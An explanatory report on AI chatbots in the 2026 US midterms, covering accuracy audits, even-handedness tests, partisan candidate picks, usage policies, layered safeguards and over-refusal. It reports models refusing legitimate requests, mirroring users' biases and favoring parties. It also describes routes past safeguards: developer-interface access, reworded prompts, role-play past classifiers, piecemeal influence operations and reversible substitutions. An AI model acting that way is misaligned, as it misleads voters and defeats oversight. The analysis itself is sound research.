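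In the IFPG audit, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date roughly a third of the time, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report on these findings.

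One likely cause of such errors is that a model's training ends months before an election, so it has to search the web for current rules. In tests that Anthropic ran earlier in 2026 with more than 600 questions about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web on 92% and 95% of the questions. The sources a chatbot uses also matter. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days. About a quarter of GPT's citations were government websites, mostly state election offices, while Claude relied on news, Wikipedia and polls and almost never cited a government site. They asked only a general question about each race, so Claude's choice of sources is only a possible explanation for its mistakes about deadlines.

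Chatbots can also fail voters by refusing to answer. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that in late October, AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, would not tell American users who had won the 2020 presidential election, though it answered people directly when they connected through other countries. Google called this a technical gap. If an audit leaves refusals out of its accuracy rate, a chatbot can score well by answering only the easy questions.

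### What a 5% error rate means

If a million voters each asked a chatbot one question about voting and 5% of the answers were wrong, 50,000 voters would get a wrong answer. In the IFPG audit, about four in ten faulty answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. At that rate, about 21,000 voters would get an answer that could make them lose their vote. If one in ten of them relied on it without checking, 2,100 would lose their vote, or about 0.2% of everyone who asked. The one in ten is a guess, because nobody has measured how often people act on a chatbot's mistakes.

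These errors are unintentional, so they aren't election interference, and they don't obviously favor a party. But they would affect some voters more than others. Everyone who asks the same chatbot about the same county may get the same wrong deadline, and Spanish speakers would get more than their share of bad answers.

The harm also depends on what these voters would have done without a chatbot. An election office's website is a better source, but some people would have asked a friend or not looked at all. In the New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Yamil Velez said a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but that AI tools are becoming more accurate.

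### How companies test for even-handedness

A chatbot can give the right polling hours and still favor one side when a voter asks about policy. Companies test for this with pairs of opposite requests. One prompt might ask for an essay arguing that voter ID laws protect elections, and the other for an essay arguing that they keep eligible people from voting. The model answers each in a separate conversation, and a grader, usually another AI model, compares the answers. If one is a confident essay and the other a short list full of caveats, the pair fails. The score is the share of pairs in which the model treated both sides with equal depth, helpfulness and care.

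*Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In October the company announced 99% for three newer models. Anthropic had commercial as well as civic reasons to publish these scores. According to Fortune (2025), President Trump barred federal agencies in July 2025 from buying AI systems that put ideology before accuracy, and his AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of pushing liberal views.

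The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a website that AI largely runs, reports that the site could not find how many pairs the October test used, who graded them or how uncertain the result was. The site ran 36 pairs of its own, with a grader from another company, and two Claude models passed 34 to 36 of them. That is encouraging but imprecise, since a model that passes 34 of 36 pairs could have a true pass rate from about 82% to 98%.

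Even a precise even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy, since two equally inaccurate essays count as even-handed. The people who write the test must also decide which disputes have two reasonable sides, because some opposing claims, such as that the 2020 election was stolen and that it was not, don't deserve equal treatment. The score also depends on requests that have a natural opposite. "What should I know about this Senate race?" has none, so the score would miss a chatbot that slants its answer by picking which facts to include.

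Equal help with essays also doesn't show how a model would choose if forced to. The research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of 479 midterm races and told them not to hedge. It asked each question three times with web search on. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives the counts in *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
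| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Party it usually chose | Democrat, 97% | Republican, 92% |

These choices mostly did not depend on the district's partisan lean. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026).

Ordinary voters would seldom see these answers, because Convovo got them through the interface for software developers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. But when NPR's reporters pushed five chatbots for lists of candidates to vote for, four produced them.

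Grok's choices also depended on how Convovo asked. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one caused the refusals.

### Does a slanted chatbot change its users' choices?

Convovo tested models but did not measure their effect on people. The closest evidence on that effect comes from two smaller experiments. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The models were not told to persuade anyone, but they tended to favor the Democrat. The Democratic lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, the equivalent of about two people in 100 switching sides. Because this compares views before and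 after the conversation, it may include some change that would have occurred without any slant.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans consulted a liberal chatbot, a conservative one, or a neutral one for comparison. They used it while forming opinions on little-known political topics and dividing public money among services such as education and policing. On both tasks, people given a liberal or conservative chatbot moved toward its side, even when it opposed their own party. Participants who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

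The researchers told the biased models to be partisan and chose topics on which few people had firm views. The result therefore applies more to a judicial race than to a presidential one. It fits the July test by Velez and colleagues, in which a one-sided account of social media changed users' opinions.

A chatbot may also slant its answers toward the user's own views instead of toward a party. David Rand, who used AI to choose candidates in a school board election, told the New York Times that it tends to mirror users' biases and frame candidates' views through them (the article was reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer). A chatbot that does this would make people more certain of their choice without changing it. It would also be harder to audit, because an auditor with a blank account would see different answers than a voter with a long history would. MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I.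 About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT-led project that is recording what the major AI systems tell people about elections.

### How outsiders can shape the answers

People with no access to a model can still influence what it tells voters. A chatbot with web search turns a question into search queries, reads some of the results and bases its answer on a few of them. Anyone who publishes a page that matches a likely query has a chance of influencing the answer, especially if few other pages cover the subject.

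Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that campaigns are thinking about how to structure their material so that AI models are more likely to use it. Marketers call this generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization, the older practice of designing pages to rank high in search results. One simple method is to use more bullet points, because chatbots seem more likely to use text formatted that way.

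How well a campaign can reach voters through its own website depends on the chatbot. In the study by Miyazaki and Thompson, almost a fifth of the pages that GPT cited were candidates' own websites. Claude almost never cited one, so a campaign that wanted to reach its users would have to get into the news instead. When two models got the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than a tenth of their sources. Advocacy groups can also reach voters through the pages chatbots find. In Convovo's test, a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%.

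A candidate who publishes accurate material about their own positions is advocating openly and may improve chatbots' answers. But this favors candidates who already have a lot written about them. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026), a volunteer who helps candidates become more visible to chatbots, describes asking ChatGPT about a House race in Ohio. ChatGPT offered a "neutral" comparison that included voting records, which the incumbent had and the challenger did not. Labandibar has a stake in the issue and gives only one example, but any challenger who has never held office would face the same problem.

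### The fake video of Talarico

Covert operations can get into chatbots' answers by the same route. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI appeared online, falsely accusing James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

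The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI summaries and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The AI summary cited pages that didn't mention it. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

The timing probably explains much of this failure. Reporters need time to investigate a new accusation, and until they publish, a search may return little except the accusation. Researchers call this gap a data void. A better answer in the first hours would have been that a video of unknown origin was circulating and no reliable source had confirmed it.

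Chatbots do better with falsehoods that have been around longer. NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and people see those without choosing to consult a chatbot.

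It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots, since any video that spreads widely on X will leave traces that a search can find. No one has published how many Texans asked chatbots about the accusation before the answers improved. Voters who had not heard of it had little reason to ask, so the chatbots probably did more to make the claim credible to people who had already seen the video and wanted to check it than to spread it to others.

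## Which political requests do AI companies refuse?

The chatbots that repeated the false accusation against Talarico were answering questions about it. Different rules apply when someone asks a chatbot to write such an accusation. Large AI companies publish usage policies, which set out what people may use their AI for, and build their products to decline some of the requests those policies forbid. For the 2026 elections, the main companies all had rules against deception that could cover lies to voters. Their rules on honest campaigning differed, and OpenAI was the strictest of the five companies below.

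### The rules for the midterms

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The current version took effect on 20 November, after the midterms, but its changelog lists no change to this line.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the ban on campaigning to making or distributing campaign messages at scale, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Without that limit, the ban's literal wording would stop a candidate from using ChatGPT for almost anything. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for staff memos, poll summaries and budgets, and for speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it for campaign emails, texts or robocalls, for chatbots that talk to voters, or to decide which voter should get which message.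 Messages tailored to particular groups break the rules even if a human reviews each one. The restrictions apply to every user, including volunteers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds everyday writing and translation to the permitted uses, and bars political ads from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's rules used to be stricter. Anthropic (2024) prohibited using Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to ask for votes or donations. Users told the company that this rule also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced the blanket ban with limits on deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter targeting. By April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) listed creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should fulfill.

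Anthropic changed its *Usage Policy* again nine days after the midterms, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The new version covers deceptive campaigns in more detail. It forbids hiding who sponsors a message, and planting material under false authorship for search engines and chatbots to repeat. But it no longer lists voter targeting as a separate offense. A campaign that used personal data to send each voter a different, honest message would have broken the rules on election day, but apparently wouldn't now.

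Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users from impersonating someone without disclosure or making misleading claims about democratic processes if they do so "in order to deceive". It has no rule against campaigning. Google may make exceptions for educational or artistic work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

Grok's rules now appear under the name SpaceXSI instead of xAI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has no section on elections, though its general bans cover some of what such a section would.

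| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False voting information | Forbids it | Forbids it as interference or demobilization | Forbids it if meant to deceive | Only a general ban on misrepresenting information |
| Impersonation | Forbids it, except for clearly disclosed parody | Forbids it | Forbids it if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Forbids it if deceptive |
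| Fake personas | Forbids them | Forbids fake voter letters, comments and endorsements | Only a general ban on deceptive actions | Forbids fake accounts and fabricated endorsements |
| Campaign messages at scale | Allows them if honest about their source; restricted voter targeting until November | Forbids them | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Images of candidates | Offers no image generator | Forbids likenesses that could pass as real, unless the person consents | Forbids them if meant to deceive | Forbids showing a person in a false light |
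| Advice on how to vote | Trains Claude not to steer users | Aims for objective answers by default | Aims to offer a range of views | No specific rule |

The last row describes how the companies want their chatbots to answer, since none of them forbids a voter to ask. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) cites a report that Grok would readily endorse candidates, but the Grok app refused to choose when Convovo tested it later that year. Officials have also influenced Grok's answers. In 2024, it began directing users to Vote.gov after five secretaries of state complained that it had given false ballot deadlines, according to Fortune (2024).

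Meta is missing from the table because its election rules are mostly about what people post. Meta (2026) requires users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads to label realistic AI video and audio, makes political advertisers disclose some uses of AI, and blocks new political ads in the last week of the campaign. Meta doesn't explain in that statement what its chatbot, Meta AI, should refuse. Bernard points to one relevant rule in the terms for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models: a ban on creating or promoting disinformation.

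### How a rule becomes a refusal

A written policy doesn't by itself control what a model does, so companies enforce their rules in several layers, each using different information. The Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and pitch their columns to editors is a useful test of what each layer can detect.

The first layer is post-training. Anthropic's character training, for instance, rewards the model for responses that reflect chosen values. Similar training can teach a model to decline a request for a false polling date, even in unfamiliar wording. A trained model can also judge what a request means, and help with one part while declining another. But it has only the conversation to go on, so it can't tell whether a request to polish a column comes from a retired teacher or an Iranian operative.

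Training makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the Washington Post asked for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, ChatGPT wrote them in the summer but refused the same prompt in early September, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards in between, but that is less likely to explain another of the newspaper's tests, in which ChatGPT wrote a fundraising email for a candidate and then refused the same request later that day.

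The second layer, the system prompt, can supply facts that are newer than the model's training, such as today's date or a warning about a hoax. Anthropic uses it to include instructions on political neutrality in every Claude.ai conversation. But a company's system prompt covers only its own products, and developers who build on the same model write their own. That may be one reason Convovo got GPT and Grok to pick candidates through the developer interface when the apps refused. ChatGPT would not have learned from either its system prompt or its training that the Iranian journalist was going to be passed off as real.

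Companies also use automated classifiers, separate programs that estimate how likely a conversation is to break a rule. A classifier takes no part in the conversation, so a user who has talked the model into playing a role still has to get past the classifier. Classifiers can also apply one standard to millions of conversations, far more than people could read.

Real abuse is rare, which makes it hard to catch without many false alarms. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's million conversations break the election rules. A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will find 45 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A company that closed every flagged account would mostly punish innocent people. Anthropic therefore tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken the policy.

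Human investigators can look beyond a single conversation. Each of the Iranian requests could be innocent on its own, since novelists need biographies for invented people and freelancers write to editors. The deception becomes clear only when someone compares the requests with one another and with the articles newspapers printed. Investigators can also trade information with other companies and with governments. Anthropic says it uses what its team learns from each case to strengthen the automated safeguards.

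This layer is slow, though. OpenAI exposed the Iranian operation 15 months after its first known article appeared. Investigators also have to choose what to look at. In the last week before the midterms, OpenAI set up an election "war room" to watch for misuse of its products and for its models acting on their own (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*).

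Companies respond to confirmed violations in different ways. According to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies the user first and may restrict the account after repeated violations. Users can appeal. Anthropic may warn users, slow down their access or end it.

### Six requests in three pairs

The written rules are easiest to compare on requests that differ in a single feature, although the products don't always follow them.

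A candidate for county commissioner asks for a letter about road repairs, which she will sign and send to the local newspaper. Another user asks for the same letter, but signed by five residents who don't exist.

Anthropic's rules allow the first letter, and Google's and xAI's rules don't forbid it. Whether OpenAI allows it depends on how the candidate uses it. One letter to an editor looks like everyday writing, but if she emails the same text to 20,000 voters, it becomes a campaign email, which OpenAI prohibits.

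Every company has a rule that could stop the second letter. OpenAI explicitly forbids fake voter letters, and Anthropic forbids fake personas that mislead people about how widely others hold a view. Google would have to rely on its general ban on deception, because its impersonation rule covers real individuals and these residents never existed. xAI forbids fabricated identities and endorsements, and Llama's ban on disinformation would probably apply too. But the two letters can be identical word for word, so if the user doesn't mention that the five names are invented, the model has no evidence that the letter is fake.

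One user wants a cartoon of a candidate feeding ballots into a shredder, for a satirical newsletter. Another wants the same scene as a realistic photograph credited to a news agency.

In October 2026 OpenAI's image tools began turning requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that may discourage voting, into cartoon-like illustrations instead of refusing them. The second user would therefore get roughly what the first one asked for. OpenAI doesn't have to guess what either user intends, but someone who wants an honest, labeled illustration can't get a realistic one. The approach is looser than in 2024, when OpenAI's image generator declined to depict any real people, including candidates.

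Google's rules would allow the cartoon. They would forbid the photograph if the user meant to deceive, and a fake press credit is strong evidence of that intent. Llama's disinformation rule would also cover the photograph. xAI forbids depicting a person in a false light and has no written exception for satire, so a strict reader could apply its rule to both pictures. Anthropic offers no image generator, but Claude could write a caption or instructions for another company's tool. Anthropic's policy allows clearly disclosed parody and forbids fabricated media presented as coming from a real news outlet.

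Image tools do not necessarily follow such rules. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six of them in October for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found that only one company had made real improvements.

A volunteer asks for a text message reminding neighbors to vote on Tuesday 3 November, the correct date. Another user asks for the same message with a false date, Wednesday 4 November.

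None of the five companies' rules forbids the first message. Even OpenAI's ban on mass campaign texts doesn't cover a reminder that favors nobody, though it would apply if the volunteer added "and vote for Ruiz". Anthropic and OpenAI clearly prohibit the second message. Google prohibits it if the user means to deceive, and Meta's disinformation rule for Llama would cover it. xAI has only its general ban on misrepresenting information. Meta also bans false voting dates on its social networks, so it could remove the message if somebody posted it there.

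The reminder with the wrong date is an easier case than the invented residents because a model can check a date. The user may be lying or mistaken, but the model doesn't have to determine which. It can write the reminder with the correct date and point out the change, which helps a mistaken user without helping a liar. This works only if the model has the correct date or looks it up.

### Deception, scale or all advocacy?

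Anthropic and Google now mainly prohibit deceptive political uses, and OpenAI also prohibits political uses at scale. Anthropic's 2024 policy prohibited all electoral advocacy, and Bernard notes that the AI search company Perplexity still prohibits use for political campaigns.

A ban on deception targets the most obvious wrong, but a model often can't detect deception, as with the five residents. Scale is also hard to judge from a conversation, because a campaign can ask for one email and send it to a million people. OpenAI deals with this by prohibiting all campaign emails, so the ban also applies to a candidate who wants to write to forty neighbors. A ban on all advocacy is the easiest to apply to a text, since a model can usually recognize a request for a vote. But it can also stop a teacher from getting help with an opinion piece on school funding.

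Supporters of strict rules can argue that a company should be cautious with a technology whose effects it doesn't understand. In 2024, OpenAI prohibited applications for political campaigning because it did not yet know how well its tools worked for personalized persuasion. Its current reason for the prohibition is to give the public and governments more time to adapt.

The evidence since then supports some of OpenAI's restrictions better than others. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters in live conversations, which is a reason to be careful about campaign chatbots. The case for banning AI-written emails is weaker, because GPT-4's written messages were only slightly more persuasive than those of professional consultants, and tailoring conversations to personal details added very little. Such a ban may therefore do little to protect voters, since campaigns can already hire copywriters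 whose messages are nearly as persuasive.

Another advantage of strict rules is that they can cover unintentional misinformation. Chatbots told to stick to the facts still made false claims about candidates, though nobody intended to deceive anyone. If an honest campaign's chatbot misinformed thousands of voters, a ban on campaign chatbots would apply, but a rule like Google's, which depends on intent, might not.

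Critics answer that strict rules hurt candidates who can't afford staff. A school board candidate may have only a $20 subscription to help her write the kind of emails that a Senate campaign can pay people to write. According to Slashdot, the Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, two of whom said in their filings that they had used it for advertising. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told the newspaper that people mostly use AI for emails, ad copy and scripts but don't admit it. If he is right, the restriction mainly holds back candidates who read the terms and obey them. Wilson also finds it inconsistent that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a post promoting that policy.

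A candidate can still write her own emails or use another company's model if one company bans her use, so "silencing" is too strong a word for the ban. In January 2024, OpenAI cut off the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The group behind it planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. But switching is easier for a well-funded group with a developer than for a lone candidate, and small campaigns would have far fewer options if every major company adopted OpenAI's rule.

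The other objection is that companies end up choosing whose arguments people can make. This applies especially to bans on deception, because opponents in an election often disagree about what is misleading. Anthropic, for example, forbids "false or misleading" information about candidates and policies. Suppose one side wants an ad claiming that a budget "cuts" health spending, and the other wants an ad replying that spending will still grow, but more slowly. A model that helps with only one of these ads favors that side, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Tests of even-handedness can catch some of these cases.

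OpenAI may also exempt particular partners from some of its rules, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. Neither policy lists campaigns as eligible for these exceptions, but a candidate who gets a refusal cannot know whether an opponent would be refused the same request.

A looser rule would address the objection about small campaigns, but the objection about corporate power calls for a rule that leaves little to judgment. A ban on all advocacy does that better than a ban on deception. A company could address both objections by forbidding only what is fairly clear-cut, such as false voting dates, invented supporters and hidden sponsors, and allowing any message that a real campaign signs.

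That would still permit a campaign chatbot that openly identifies itself and argues with voters. Requiring it to disclose that it is an AI, as Anthropic does, would make it honest but not necessarily less persuasive, since disclosure made no difference in the experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues. People who object only to deception can accept such a chatbot, but those who worry about AI's power to persuade would need a rule like OpenAI's.

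## What do refusals stop, and what do they miss?

In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused all 300 requests for help with election abuse, such as writing misinformation. It also helped with all 300 legitimate requests, such as those for campaign content and civic education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, which works out to one mistake in 600 requests.

A model that refuses 300 harmful requests out of 300 could still fail to refuse up to about 1% of similar ones. Anthropic also wrote the requests, decided which were harmful, and graded the answers. But the result is believable, because a single request often contains everything the model needs to judge it, as with a flyer giving a false polling date, which is harmful no matter who asks for it.

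### Long conversations and whole campaigns

Anthropic also simulated conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time.

Part of the drop may occur because a conversation requires several decisions about whether to help. If it requires ten, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time will get all ten right only about 90% of the time. The decisions are also harder, because the purpose of a conversation may emerge slowly and each step may differ only a little from one the model has already helped with. If the model doesn't refuse until the eighth step, the user still has the results of the first seven.

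The scores don't show how serious the failures were. A model that wrote one slanted paragraph and a model that produced a complete set of fake supporters could both count as having failed once.

Even a 6% failure rate matters if someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts would also leave a record, and Anthropic monitors the models more closely after release than it did in these tests.

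Before releasing Opus 4.7 and the more capable Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that even these two would need substantial human direction.

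This comparison is more informative than a refusal rate alone. If a model can't run a campaign, its refusals make no difference to this risk, so refusals began to matter much more once models could do most of the work.

High test scores did not keep influence operations off Claude altogether, as Anthropic's September report on misuse shows.

### Chatbots reject false claims but illustrate them

The Brennan Center tested six popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Its researchers drew on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results, and presented the chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, according to Ahmed, who works at the center. But they made smaller mistakes. Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an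 election, but added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

Other tests of text answers had similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that none of six models affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of the claims and Gemini to 18%. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot pointed out the false premise.

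Chatbots reject a user's false claim more easily than they refuse an instruction to argue for one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model was told to argue either for or against it. When told to argue for a theory, the standard model raised belief in it about as much as a version without guardrails.

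The Brennan Center's researchers then asked for deceptive images, video and audio about elections, and every tool they tested produced convincing fakes. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, and another showed an invented raid on a voter registration drive. A third was a fake federal government memo, on official-looking letterhead, reporting millions of ineligible voters.

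Ahmed and Doyle reported that when the center repeated its image requests in October, only one company had made real improvements. The table shows the differences Ahmed describes.

| Tool | First tests, 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Sometimes made realistic fakes; its fast and slow versions treated a fake government memo differently | Made cartoons of election fraud; the slow version refused the memo |
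| Gemini (Google) | Put a visible watermark on its images | No longer added a visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| Runway | Drew a ballot-tampering scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots | – |

During the tests, one of Grok's responses included the sentence "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities." A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence, but this one matches the written policy, which has no section on elections.

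One likely reason the same companies do so well with text and so badly with images is that a false claim has a known answer. A chatbot asked about rigged machines doesn't need to refuse, because it can explain what is wrong with the claim. But a request for a picture often makes no claim. People legally put ballots in drop boxes in many states, and a picture of someone doing so may become a lie only when somebody adds a caption. This doesn't excuse the government memo, because the request for it included the false claim.

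Runway's picture shows the weakness of a partial refusal. The tool replaced the one detail that suggested fraud and drew everything else, and Ahmed found that such a substitution is easy to reverse. OpenAI's cartoons are a better compromise because they remove the realism that could lead people to mistake the picture for evidence. Cartoons can still mislead, and OpenAI applies its bans on election interference to them as well.

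The researchers also gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. The center repeated this test after a California law began requiring hidden labels in AI-made images, and the chatbots still failed. Ahmed explains in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) that most of them don't look for the labels. Without a label, a chatbot has to judge from the picture itself, and a good fake has few visible signs of being fake.

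A chatbot may therefore tell a voter who asks about the drop-box picture that it is real. Refusing to make fakes doesn't prevent this, because the fake may come from any tool. Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated the accusation in the Russia-linked video of James Talarico, although making the video didn't require either chatbot.

Fake evidence of fraud can also do harm without changing a vote. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation.

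*Fake Image Factories*, an earlier study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, provides a rough baseline. It tested 40 requests on each of four image generators before the 2024 election, including requests for photos of Joe Biden sick in a hospital bed and of ballots in a dumpster. The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts, although three of the four had rules against it. Midjourney produced it in 65% of its attempts, which implies about one in three for the other tools combined.

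The Brennan Center found that every tool produced convincing fakes, not that every request succeeded, and the two studies used different requests and tools, so their results don't show that refusals have since fallen from 59% to zero. But the Brennan Center's repeated requests do show that Meta AI and Gemini became more permissive within a few months. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) had already described a similar change in AI video, where public figures used to be off-limits.

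### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. For example, a chatbot protects nobody by refusing to write a sample fake polling notice for an election official who wants to warn voters, or a misleading campaign leaflet for a teacher whose class will analyze it.

A chatbot's refusal rate on forbidden requests means little without its rate on legitimate ones, since a chatbot that refused everything would stop all abuse. Even a balanced test like Anthropic's can understate how many legitimate requests a chatbot would refuse in real use, because forbidden requests make up only about 0.4% of election conversations on Claude.ai, based on Anthropic's figures for September. The table applies that share to two hypothetical chatbots, each with 100,000 election conversations.

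| | Strict chatbot | Lenient chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden requests refused | 100% | 95% |
| Share of legitimate requests refused | 10% | 0.5% |
| Score on a test with 300 of each | 95% | about 97% |
| Forbidden requests refused, of 400 | 400 | 380 |
| Legitimate requests refused, of 99,600 | 9,960 | 498 |

The two chatbots get nearly the same test score, but the strict one turns away about 9,500 more honest users to stop 20 more forbidden requests. That might be worthwhile if one of the 20 was for a cloned voice telling thousands of people not to vote, but it isn't if most were for clumsy posts that nobody would have read.

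Both extremes occurred among image generators in 2024. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 descriptions of photographs. They sent every description to three image services each week for 18 weeks, a total of 7,200 requests per service.

For more than two months, Stability AI blocked almost no requests. Then in late October, only two weeks before the election, it suddenly began to block about 64% of them, including 96% of those showing someone on a presidential ticket, with no clear change in its rules. This stopped possible fakes, but it also stopped ordinary pictures of a candidate at a rally.

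OpenAI blocked 17% of requests over the whole period, but it did so inconsistently. When it blocked one version of a description, it blocked a reworded version with the same meaning only 25% of the time. The 17% understates how much OpenAI prevented, because its system automatically rewrote the requests it accepted, and only about 1% of the requests still named a politician afterward. For example, someone who asked for Tim Walz on the campaign trail got an unnamed male politician instead.

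Greene and colleagues also note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the election. That number doesn't measure how much deception the refusals prevented, because some of those users surely planned to deceive people, while others must have wanted a joke or an illustration. The refusals were all correct if the rule forbids every realistic picture of a candidate, but many were probably over-refusals if it forbids only deception.

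In 2024, reporters for Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* asked five AI products about five election myths and recorded whether each product clearly debunked the myth or refused to respond. Only Perplexity debunked all five. A refusal avoids spreading a myth, but a voter who half believed it before asking will probably still half believe it afterward. Companies seem to have learned this, since the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests argued against the false claims instead of avoiding the subject.

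### Models that anyone can alter

Even perfect refusals apply only to models whose makers or hosts want them. StarryAI, the third service in the study by Greene and colleagues, ran an altered version of Stable Diffusion XL, an earlier open-weight model from Stability AI. StarryAI blocked none of the 7,200 requests, while Stability AI's own service was blocking nearly every picture of the presidential candidates. StarryAI's users needed no technical skill, because the service ran the model for them.

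Refusals by the leading companies can still delay the use of AI for political manipulation. In Anthropic's test of autonomous influence operations, models older than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could not complete more than half of the tasks even without safeguards. Someone using an altered open-weight model of similar ability would presumably still have to do much of the work. The delay ends when open-weight models catch up. It is already over for easier jobs, such as writing tweets or arguing with voters, which researchers have trained small models to do.

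Running a large model privately requires suitable computers and someone who can maintain them, which is a real obstacle for a lone activist but trivial for a government. Some state-backed operators have still kept using ChatGPT and Claude, which suggests that convenience matters even to them.

Refusals could make influence operations harder to detect by driving operators to private models, where no company can read their prompts. Letting a suspicious user keep chatting for a while can be more useful to investigators than driving the user away immediately, but the company then risks helping with the operation.

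### Harmless requests, combined elsewhere

The Iranian operators' requests to ChatGPT looked innocent one by one, and the deception happened outside the chatbot.

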